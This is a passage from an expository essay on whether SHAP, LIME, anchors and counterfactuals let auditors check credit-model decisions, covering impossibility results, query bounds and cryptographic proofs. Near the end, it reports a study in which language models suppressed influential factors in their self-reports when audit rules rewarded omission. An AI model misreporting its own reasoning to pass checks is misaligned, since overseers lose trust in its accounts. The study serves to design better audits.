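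Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features and expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem doesn't cover a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, though such a feature can also get a misleading score, as a later example shows.

### Opposite models with the same score

The proof is short for a model with one feature, because completeness then fixes its score:

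$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

The first term comes from the model's prediction for the applicant. The second is an average over all the baseline borrowers, most of whom may be very different from the applicant.

Take an applicant with a credit score of 600, and suppose that 20% of past borrowers have scores between 580 and 620, spread evenly over that range. Two models could behave as follows:

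| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at a credit score of 580 | 32% | 28% |
| Risk at 600, the applicant's score | 30% | 30% |
| Risk at 620 | 28% | 32% |
| Average risk for borrowers between 580 and 620 | 30% | 30% |
| Average risk for the other 80% of borrowers | 20% | 20% |
| Average risk for all borrowers | 22% | 22% |
| Importance score for the credit score | +8 | +8 |

The importance score is 8 points for both models, even though the applicant should try to raise their credit score under the first and should not under the second.

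Changing the predictions for distant borrowers also changes the importance score without affecting anyone near the applicant. If the other 80% had an average risk of 30%, the score would be 0, and if they had an average risk of 40%, it would be −8. In general, let $g$ be the model's behaviour near the applicant, $m$ the share of the baseline in that neighbourhood, $\bar g$ the average prediction there, and $c$ the average prediction elsewhere. Then the score equals any chosen $\phi$ if

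$$c = \frac{g(x) - m\,\bar g - \phi}{1 - m}$$

This has a solution whenever $m$ is less than 1, which the first assumption guarantees. The second assumption guarantees that some model has this $c$. The full proof uses a straight line from one edge of the neighbourhood, with its slope adjusted until the average is right. A model with more features can leave the others unused, and linearity then gives this feature the same score. A model that returns probabilities can't reach every $\phi$, because $c$ must stay between 0 and 1, but the two models in the table only need values in that range.

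The theorem follows because an auditor who sees +8 must flag both models with the same probability $h$. The specificity is then at most $1 - h$ and the sensitivity at most $h$, so their sum is at most 1.

The problem in this example arises because the score compares the applicant with a whole population, while the applicant is asking about a small change to their own value. Impossible borrowers are not the cause, because with only one feature, sampling cannot combine values from different people, and marginal and conditional sampling give the same score.

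### How often the inference fails

Critics can reply that this is a worst case. Two difficult models are enough to lower the minimum, and an auditor of ordinary banks might never encounter either one.

Bilodeau and colleagues first consider a very simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $na - 1$. If the baseline averages zero, the importance score is $a(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n) - 1$. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}X^n)$. When $\mathbb{E}X^n$ is between one half and 1, that range includes the interval from 0.5 to 2, and $a$ falls in this interval with probability of about 0.286. An auditor who infers the direction of the effect from the sign of the score is therefore wrong for more than a quarter of these models.

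For example, suppose $n = 2$, with half of the baseline at −0.8 and half at 0.8. If $a = 1$, the importance score is −0.64, yet a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The score has the wrong sign for about 31% of the models.

The published statement of this result omits the requirement that the baseline average zero. The omission matters because a baseline fixed at 0.9 meets the stated condition, but the signs then disagree only when $a$ is between 0.50 and 0.53, which happens for about 1% of the models. So an auditor who wants to know the effect of a small change can considerably improve the odds that the signs agree by choosing a baseline close to the applicant.

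Their second answer is an experiment with trained neural networks. They trained ten networks, each with a different random seed, on each of five tabular data sets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* and the ages of abalone) and three image data sets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). They then examined 20 test cases per network.

To find the right answers for two tasks, the researchers made 20 copies of each case and varied one numerical feature across them, by up to 10% of the feature's full range in the data above or below its real value. The first task was to say whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did. The second was to say whether moving the feature changed the output by an unusually large amount, compared with the same test on 100 other cases. The researchers tried 40 cut-offs for each method's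 scores and recorded the rates of correct and false alarms.

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, and on images every method was. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, though in many cases they did no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables are often simple enough for a slope to describe them well. For integrated gradients, a baseline that set every feature to its average was generally worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, and a user could not have known this in advance from the data.

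The test suits local methods because it defines the right answer by what happens close to each case. That seems fair to me as a test of recourse, where applicants ask about small changes to their own case, but it would be a poor test of whether SHAP explains how an applicant differs from the average. The experiment also left out tree-based models and yes-or-no features, so the results may not carry over to a credit model built from trees or to a recorded protected attribute.

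### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for much less than a correct verdict. Their question is whether an explanation rules out anything at all about a model's other predictions. They define this in steps:

1. The auditor starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that might be the bank's, such as all decision trees.
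2. The bank reveals its prediction for one applicant, which leaves the smaller class $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.
3. The bank adds an explanation, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models that give both this prediction and this explanation.
4. The auditor draws a random sample $S$ of other applicants and compares the sets of predictions that the two classes could make for them.

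The explanation is informative if the second class can sometimes make fewer sets of predictions than the first:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

An explanation can pass by excluding a single pattern of predictions in one small region, so failing is serious.

How much an auditor can infer from a gradient depends on the class of models being considered. If the auditor knows that the model is linear, the prediction and gradient for one applicant determine it completely. But if the model can have tiny ripples, as in $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$, its slope can swing between −4 and 6 even though its output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001. An auditor who can't rule out such ripples learns nothing from the slope at one applicant about any other applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity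 to small enough changes, but how small the changes must be depends on how quickly the slope varies, which the auditor may not know.

Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP with marginal sampling, anchors, and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 20,000 and debts above 500", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a case that gets the opposite decision.

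| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slopes; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a known maximum depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
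| Any counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth; functions with a known slope limit, if the bank also reports the counterfactual's raw score |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The nearest counterfactual does well because anyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. But in practice, software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

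SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled applicants in a separate tiny leaf and predict anything there without changing the first applicant's scores. SHAP also fails for sums of one-feature functions, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. For example, an auditor can't infer anything about debt payments of 1,199 a month from a correct score for payments of 1,200.

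A tree of maximum depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it can't isolate everyone in a large enough sample, and the scores then rule out some patterns. This limit may be of little practical use for a large model. A sum of 500 trees, each of depth 6, can be rewritten as one tree of depth up to 3,000. The theorem applies to that tree, but the proof would need a sample of about $2^{3000}$ applicants.

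The negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals hold for any finite number of explanations, so supplying more of them doesn't help. Extra information about the model does, such as a limit on a tree's depth or, for gradients, a guarantee that the slope changes slowly within a stated distance of the applicant. An auditor with access to the parameters can check a tree's depth, whereas one without access would have to trust the bank's account of it.

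The definition counts every model in the class as possible, however unlikely. By that standard, if the model could be any decision tree, its predictions for a thousand applicants also reveal nothing about its prediction for the next. Yet people do learn from samples, because trained models are rarely so erratic. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition to future work. They accept that explanations can still help with debugging and exploring data, but object to relying on them where someone needs a guarantee.

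One model's scores may also not apply to another model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, and reports that the top SHAP feature changes between models in 68% of 77 public data sets. This is a problem if an auditor's approval is meant to cover future versions of the bank's model, but not if it covers only one fixed model, because the scores then need only be faithful to that model.

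### Features that decide the output but score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticize Shapley values. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have an exact Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

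*Explainability is Not a Game* gives the example of a decision tree that predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. The tree predicts one activity for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts four for arts students from non-urban homes, seven for arts students from urban homes, and none for the rest. For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one activity, but its SHAP score is 0. The urban home gets 0.08 and the field of study gets −0.5.

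If the tree predicted two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven, honours status would get a score of 0.28 and rank first, even though nothing about honours students would have changed.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a smaller example with two yes-or-no features. With its outputs rescaled to look like default risks, it could describe a lender whose four kinds of applicant are equally common:

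| | Branch 0 | Branch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No court judgment | 0% | 40% |
| Court judgment | 30% | 30% |

The average risk is 25%. For an applicant at branch 1 with a judgment, adding the judgment first raises the average from 25% to 30%, while adding it after the branch lowers the average from 35% to 30%. The judgment's SHAP score is the mean of these two changes, which is 0. The branch therefore gets all 5 points separating this applicant's risk from the average, even though every applicant with a judgment has a risk of 30%, whatever their branch. All four combinations are common and the features are independent, so neither sparse data nor the choice between marginal and conditional sampling can explain the result.

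In SHAP's defence, both effects of the judgment are real, and a score of zero correctly reports their average. Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on which outputs count as the same. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, being at branch 1 guarantees a refusal, so the branch is relevant to the decision even though it is irrelevant to the exact figure. But the judgment guarantees a refusal too, so an auditor who took its zero score to mean that it played no part would be wrong under either definition.

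How common the problem is depends on how severe an error must be to count. Huang and Marques-Silva checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output. In over 99% of them, some irrelevant feature had a non-zero score. That mostly reflects a difference in definitions, since SHAP counts a feature's effect on the average output, which the definition of relevance ignores. None of the functions had the complete reversal seen in the student example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a non-zero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features.

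Critics also objected that small classifiers with a few discrete outputs are unlike real models. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) replied with models that predict numbers, including continuous models with a limited slope. Even in these models, a feature that determines the output can score zero. The fault therefore doesn't require sudden jumps in the output, but the examples are constructed by hand and don't show how often it occurs in trained models.

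*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula. One proposed replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the output and to 0 otherwise. In the lending example, the judgment then gets a score of 1 and the branch gets 0. These corrected scores are never negative, so an applicant can't use them to decide whether to raise or lower a feature.

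Whether features are sufficient also depends on which inputs are considered. Under the full definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output the same for every combination of the other features, including impossible ones. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check this only against a sample, which may be the training data. In the lender example, where the protected attribute A always equals the district Z, each feature is sufficient on its own when checked against such a sample, and each gets a score of one half whether the model calculates A or Z.

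They compared the corrected rankings with SHAP's on ten tables and a set of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the small iris data set, 0.37 on census records and 0 on the digits. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the smallest data sets. A low overlap shows that the two methods can't replace each other, but not which one an auditor should use.

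### When a zero score does mean that a feature is unused

Auditors often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over many people, hoping that a feature with a tiny average has no effect. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this inference is invalid for real records, but that a simple change makes it valid.

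The lender with features A and Z shows why. Suppose its model returns 2 at (1,0) and 3 at (0,1), two combinations that no real borrower has. A then has a SHAP score of zero for every real borrower, although the model uses A. If the auditor calculates scores for these two combinations with the same baseline, A gets a score of 1 in both.

In their own, stronger example, the real cases lie on a ring. The model's output varies with feature 1 even among those cases, but feature 1 has a SHAP score of zero for all of them.

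The remedy is to calculate scores over every combination of the features' observed values, including combinations that don't appear in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's score is zero for all of these combinations if and only if the feature has no effect on the model's output across them. In practice, the auditor shuffles each column of the data separately, calculates SHAP scores for the shuffled records using those same records as the baseline, and averages the scores' absolute values. A small average limits how much the predictions could change if the feature were removed from the model. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when it approximates the exact Shapley values poorly.

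This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores for one applicant. It is also consistent with the finding that finitely many explanations can be uninformative, because a result for every combination is much stronger than a result for a sample, which gives only statistical assurance.

The drawback is that the test relies entirely on unrealistic inputs. Shuffling every column separately produces more impossible combinations of feature values than ordinary SHAP does, and a model that responds to the postcode only for such combinations will fail the test.

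### Querying the model directly

An auditor who can run the model on shuffled records can also vary the feature in question and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and work out how many queries it takes.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a feature can raise the output by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range of length $\delta$, and knows that the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, the slope limit means that it must still be above its starting level within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. The telltale stretch has a length of $2\varepsilon/L$, which is a share $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$ of the whole range. A random query misses it with a probability of 1 minus that share, and $n$ queries must all miss for the test to fail:

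$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The specificity is 1, because a model that never responds to the feature never triggers the alarm.

For example, the bank may say that an applicant's age makes no difference within ten years of their present age. The auditor looks for a rise in risk of at least 1 percentage point over the next ten years, and knows that the risk can't change by more than 2 points per year. The ages that would reveal such a rise then span one year, a tenth of the range, and 29 random queries have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

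The formula assumes that the peak lies well inside the range. If the risk is highest at the very end of the range, half of the stretch falls outside it, and the auditor needs 59 queries. If the auditor instead divides the range into eleven equal parts and queries the middle of each, those eleven queries are certain to find the rise wherever it is. By comparison, a single SHAP explanation of the bank's six-feature model could take 6,400 runs.

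The same slope limit doesn't solve the problem for SHAP. The two credit-score models that behave in opposite ways but have equal SHAP scores both change their output by only 4 points over the 40-point neighbourhood, so only a very tight limit would exclude them.

Searching several features at once takes far more queries, because the auditor has to find the right combination of values. With $p$ features, the share becomes $\bigl(2\varepsilon/(L\delta)\bigr)^p$. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear, with a slope limit of 1 and changes of 5% in the pixels and 1% in the output. The share is 0.4 for one pixel and about 0.0001 for ten. They estimate that 90% sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries, but their formula gives 88% for that number and requires about 22,000 for 90%.

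If the peak lies at the edge of the range for all ten pixels, the number of random queries required rises to over 22 million. A regular grid with three values per pixel is certain to succeed in either case with 59,049 queries. For twenty pixels, random search requires about 210 million queries even in the formula's favourable case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries can avoid this exponential growth if the auditor knows only the model's slope limit.

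Auditors usually know which feature they want to test. An auditor who has a copy of the watermark doesn't need to search through combinations of pixels, and can instead add it to an X-ray and compare the model's outputs before and after. If the auditor tests each feature of an application separately, holding the others fixed, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features.

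The slope limit is harder to obtain. A bank may not know it, and a model built from decision trees has none, because its output changes in steps. In either case, the auditor can choose the smallest share of the range worth detecting and use that in the formula instead. A share of 1% requires about 300 random queries, as in the test for responsive pairs. For a protected attribute coded 0 or 1, the auditor doesn't need the formula. Switching the code while holding the applicant's other features fixed, then comparing the two outputs, shows whether the attribute affects the output for that applicant.

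## Whether an outside auditor can check the explanations supplied

Refused applicants and the charities that help them usually can't query the bank's model directly. They have to judge whether the bank's explanations are true using only those explanations and the decisions they came with.

### The bank's interest in its own explanations

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. When engineers cooperate to debug the bank's model, they all want the most revealing explanation they can get. A refused applicant and the bank have opposing interests, because the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory. The bank therefore benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest. People who deal with each other for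 years also have a reason to explain themselves honestly, since a false explanation loses them trust later, but an applicant may deal with the bank's model only once.

The bank can act on this interest without stating anything false, because it chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data, a standard set of loan records with 20 features. Each explanation correctly describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and the bank can pick one that doesn't mention an awkward feature. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient. So a bank with two equally accurate models can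 choose between two sets of explanations.

The effect of the reference data is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for living in a certain district and 1 point for every 100 of monthly debt payments. An applicant lives in that district, as do half of all borrowers, and pays 1,200 a month. The average payment is 700 among all borrowers and 600 among those in the district.

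| Reference data | SHAP score for postcode | SHAP score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | +5 | +5 |
| Borrowers in the applicant's district | 0 | +6 |

Both rows are correct. The bank could defend the second as a fair comparison between neighbours, but that row also removes the postcode from the refusal letter. A regulator could limit the bank's freedom by prescribing the method and the reference data, but the bank would still choose the model. Researchers have also built models whose explanations hide the models' reliance on a protected attribute, as Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *ExpProof*.

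### Checking explanations against pooled decisions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask what applicants who pool their information, or a regulator with no better access, could check. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each. The auditor can't choose the cases or query the model about others.

A local explanation can be treated as a region around a loan applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below 20,000 and monthly debt payments above 500. The region is a box on the plot of income and debt, and the rule is "refuse". Anchors have this form, while gradients and LIME fit it less directly, as a small ball around the applicant with a linear rule inside it.

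If $R_x$ is the region for applicant $x$, $g_x$ is the rule and $f$ is the model, the local loss is the share of cases in the region that the rule gets wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

A company can always reduce the local loss to zero by shrinking the region until it holds only the applicant, but such an explanation only repeats the decision. The framework therefore also measures the share of all cases that fall in each region. The smallest of these shares is the explanations' locality, $\lambda$. The auditor picks a tolerable local loss, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many of the company's explanations exceed it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this count to an average loss because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

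Suppose that 0.5% of applicants fall in the box described in the letter. A charity that has pooled 2,000 decisions can expect about ten from inside it. If all ten are refusals, the rule could still be wrong for up to 26% of the people it covers, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 cases from the box, or about 12,000 pooled decisions. A rule that is wrong half of the time is easier to detect, because five cases have a 97% chance of including an exception, and the charity needs about 1,000 decisions to find five. If the box holds half as many people, the charity needs twice as many decisions in each case.

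The general results follow the same pattern. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of two margins of error, one on the tolerable loss and one on the final estimate. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. In the other direction, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits the cases in two and checks the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this auditor succeeds with

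$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\gamma$ is the tolerable loss and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the two margins. When the margins are small, both amounts grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, so the data needed are in inverse proportion to the share of cases in the smallest region.

The lower bound is a worst case, and an auditor who knows that the bank's model is simple might manage with less. But the difficulty arises even when the explanations are simple, each a box with one decision, and for almost any distribution of applicants.

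Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, support the result in a different way. They study how much data it takes to learn the average decision in the neighbourhood of each case, which is what an auditor of anchors has to estimate. The amount depends on the size of the largest group of cases in which no case falls inside another's neighbourhood, with some further conditions on the model. Many small, separate neighbourhoods allow a large group. They also prove that sometimes no fixed amount of data is enough, even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the averages depend on who applies as well as on what the model decides.

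### How small the regions become

How much these bounds matter in practice depends on how many cases a typical region holds. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three spheres with the same centre and nearly the same radius. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite on the inner and outer ones. With two features, the spheres are circles.

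The company must explain the decision for someone on the outer sphere by choosing a ball around that person and a linear rule inside it. The spheres curve away from any flat boundary, so the rule gets many cases wrong if the ball is large. A small ball reduces this problem but contains very few cases. With $d$ features, either the rule is wrong for at least one sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all cases.

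| Features | Largest share of cases in a reasonably accurate region | Expected cases among 50,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 243 | 206 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.00004 |

With six features, a region could hold enough borrowers for an auditor to check the rule, but with 20, finding 60 cases there would take about 70 billion applicants, far more than the number of people alive.

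Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg built the example to be hard for linear rules, and real credit records don't lie on spheres. They argue that explanations used in practice are just as local, but their argument is mainly about images, where a map of important pixels is so specific to one picture that they would hardly expect it to predict decisions about others. They didn't measure this. They accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features, so a charity may be able to check a small credit model with broad rules.

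SHAP falls outside the framework, and the bounds don't apply to it, because a list of Shapley values comes with neither a region nor a rule. That doesn't make SHAP scores easier to check. A score such as "Debt payments +11" implies nothing about any other applicant that a pooled decision could contradict. An auditor who sees the raw predictions can check that the scores add up, but a bank could easily invent scores that pass this check.

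Pooling more decisions doesn't help the auditor if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP scores from such a tree are compatible with any pattern of decisions about other sampled applicants, so the auditor cannot show from pooled decisions alone that the scores came from the wrong model.

### Explanations from an honest company

Yadav and colleagues reach more hopeful conclusions in *XAudit* because their auditor chooses every query, knows what type of model the company uses, and assumes that the company's decisions and explanations are truthful. Their auditor also uses the explanations to find out whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as postcode, rather than checking the explanations themselves.

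For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the nearest input on the decision boundary differs from the applicant's input $x$ by

$$x' - x = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w$$

Each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so the postcode differs between the applicant and the counterfactual if and only if its weight isn't zero. A single counterfactual is therefore enough to show whether the model uses the postcode. The formula assumes that every feature can take any numerical value and that the company reports the nearest point exactly.

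Anchors help less reliably. Each anchor gives the auditor a region in which the decision is known, so the auditor can make up points inside it and use them in place of queries to narrow down the weights. In the worst case, the region is only a ray on which the decision was already obvious, and the anchor saves no queries. In an experiment on census income data with more typical regions, an auditor with anchors needed less than half as many queries as one without them to estimate the weights at least as accurately.

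For decision trees, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision, for example "income below 20,000, then debts above 500". If the feature being audited, such as postcode, appears on the path, the auditor stops and reports that the model is sensitive to it. Otherwise, the auditor changes one value on the path so that the next application goes down a different branch. *XAudit* compares this method with random testing, averaging over 1,000 runs. The audited feature was sex in the census and credit data, and the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

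| Data | Tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These reductions are large, but every tree in the comparison used the feature. To confirm that a tree doesn't use the feature, the auditor has to explore all of it, which can take about as many queries as the tree has nodes. The method can also raise a false alarm when a tree tests for sex but reaches the same decision on both branches, because sex then appears on the path without affecting anyone's result.

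Unlike an importance score, a path also reveals part of the model itself, so a company might be reluctant to hand it over. The strongest results in *XAudit* come from explanations of this kind, and none of those results concerns SHAP or LIME.

### When the company may lie

The auditor can't detect whether the company is answering every query with a different model from the one it uses on applicants. To address this, *XAudit* suggests that a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

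A company might instead give true decisions with false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. The auditor can then test an anchor by sampling points from its region. If the company claims that 95% of cases in the region get the same decision, the auditor compares this with the share in a sample of $n$ points. A standard bound limits the chance that the sample share differs from the true share by $\Delta$ or more:

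$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\tau - \tau| \geq \Delta\bigr) \leq 2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}$$

The bound requires about 18,400 points for an estimate within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. If the company claims that its rule has no exceptions, about 300 points are enough to catch a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, but that still checks only one explanation. The auditor could have tested the postcode directly with about 300 random pairs and no explanations. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who thinks the company is likely to lie should skip the anchors and test directly.

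Counterfactuals are harder to verify. One query confirms that the reported point gets the opposite decision, but the auditor also needs to know that no closer point does, which is computationally hard to check for some types of model. Yadav and colleagues propose sampling inside the ball between the applicant and the reported point and moving to any closer counterexample found, but acknowledge that this may not always work.

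Auditors who can check only some features also have to decide which ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that the obvious choice, checking the factors reported as most important, rewards leaving factors out. They asked language models to report how much each part of an input influenced an answer, and compared the reports with tests that changed one part at a time. If a factor truly changes the answer with probability $\Delta$, the model reports $p$, and the auditor runs $n$ tests, the expected penalty for a checked factor is

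$$(p - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1 - \Delta)}{n}$$

Suppose a factor changes the answer half of the time, and the auditor checks a factor by testing it three times. If the auditor checks this one, an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083, only because three tests give a noisy estimate. A report of zero receives an average penalty of 0.333 if the auditor checks the factor and no penalty otherwise, and an auditor who follows the reported ranking won't check it. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the report, honest reporting gives the lowest average penalty. Setting aside even a small part of the budget for checks chosen independently of the report makes honest reporting better than denying every factor.

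Five commercial language models switched between honest reports and suppression almost exactly as the argument predicts. However, the experiment stated the payoffs explicitly, so it mainly shows that the models could follow incentives. The argument is more useful than the experiment for auditing a bank. If the auditor investigates only the top features in the bank's explanations, the bank gains by keeping the postcode out of those top features, so the auditor should also check some features that the bank reports as unimportant.

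### What more access would change

An auditor who can query the model freely has much less of a data shortage. If a region holds only one case in 19,683, the auditor can invent 300 applications inside it and run them all instead of waiting for real applicants. Some of these may be applications nobody would ever submit, and the model's output for them is an extrapolation. The local loss concerns real cases, so the auditor still needs to know which combinations of feature values occur.

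Bordt and colleagues argue that query access to the model makes the company's explanations redundant. Even the most basic check of whether an explanation matches the model requires queries, and an auditor who can query the model can test its decisions for discrimination directly. They leave open how many legally relevant properties such tests can establish. Query access also doesn't prevent the company from answering with a different model.

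An auditor who has the model's parameters can recalculate the explanation instead of trusting the company's version, and can try other methods and settings. Recalculating would reveal scores that the company invented or calculated wrongly. It wouldn't show which of several correct explanations the applicant should have received, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that this question has an answer.

With the training data, an auditor can check whether the reference data are a fair sample, estimate how many people fall in each region, and retrain the model with other settings to see whether the explanations change. Zaccour and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers a company's methodology, documentation and internal evaluations. These records might show that a bank tried several explanation methods and kept the one whose explanations never included postcodes, which no analysis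 of the final scores could reveal.

### Cryptographic proof that an explanation came from the model

Companies often refuse deeper access because they regard the model as a trade secret. *ExpProof* describes a way for an auditor to check one part of a company's account without seeing the model's parameters. It combines two cryptographic tools, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. A commitment is a short string that the company publishes in advance, which reveals nothing about the parameters but fits only one set of them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

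The bank commits to its model once. After that, each applicant receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The system has to deal with several places where the bank could interfere:

- *Sampling.* LIME runs the model on random inputs near the applicant, and a bank could choose convenient ones. The bank and the applicant therefore each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the inputs.
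- *The model's outputs.* The proof covers the output for every sampled input, so the bank can't use another model for some of them.
- *The fitted line.* Repeating LIME's regression inside the proof would be slow. The bank instead proves that its solution is within a small margin of the best possible one, which is much cheaper than finding the solution again.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues tested the system on three data sets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. With 300 sampled inputs per explanation, a neural network's proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes in size. Converting the networks to the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs require lowered their accuracy by about 1%.

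Applicants can therefore check their own explanations almost instantly, without pooling anything. The bank does the slower work of producing the proofs. One version of LIME averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so the test server would need about 41 days to produce proofs for 50,000 applicants one at a time. That seems manageable for a lender, although many real credit models are much larger than those tested.

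The same system can produce proofs for a variant called BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. An ordinary LIME explanation can be empty for an applicant far from the decision boundary, because every sampled input gets the same decision. BorderLIME's proofs took 4.85 minutes, and its explanations were as faithful as ordinary LIME's or more so.

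A valid proof establishes that the bank ran the stated method on the committed model. It doesn't establish that the method suits the audit question, that the explanation is faithful or stable, or that the settings are sensible. If the bank commits to a LIME width so narrow that every score is close to zero, the proofs will confirm those scores. The proof also takes the application as given, so it can't reveal that the bank entered the wrong credit score. Nor does it protect against a bank that trained its model to produce harmless-looking explanations, a problem *ExpProof* leaves to proofs of training.

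*ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method for building models from decision trees. The company commits to a data set and proves that the stated training procedure produced the model from it. The proof would expose a company that had secretly changed the procedure, but it doesn't show that the data are genuine or fairly chosen. Following the stated procedure on biased records can still produce a model that uses postcode as a proxy for race.

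Size is the main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs on the largest models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four AI vendors and found that none offers such proofs of its models' outputs. For the most advanced models, the delay and the computation required are still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. The proofs are much easier to produce for credit models with a few dozen features.

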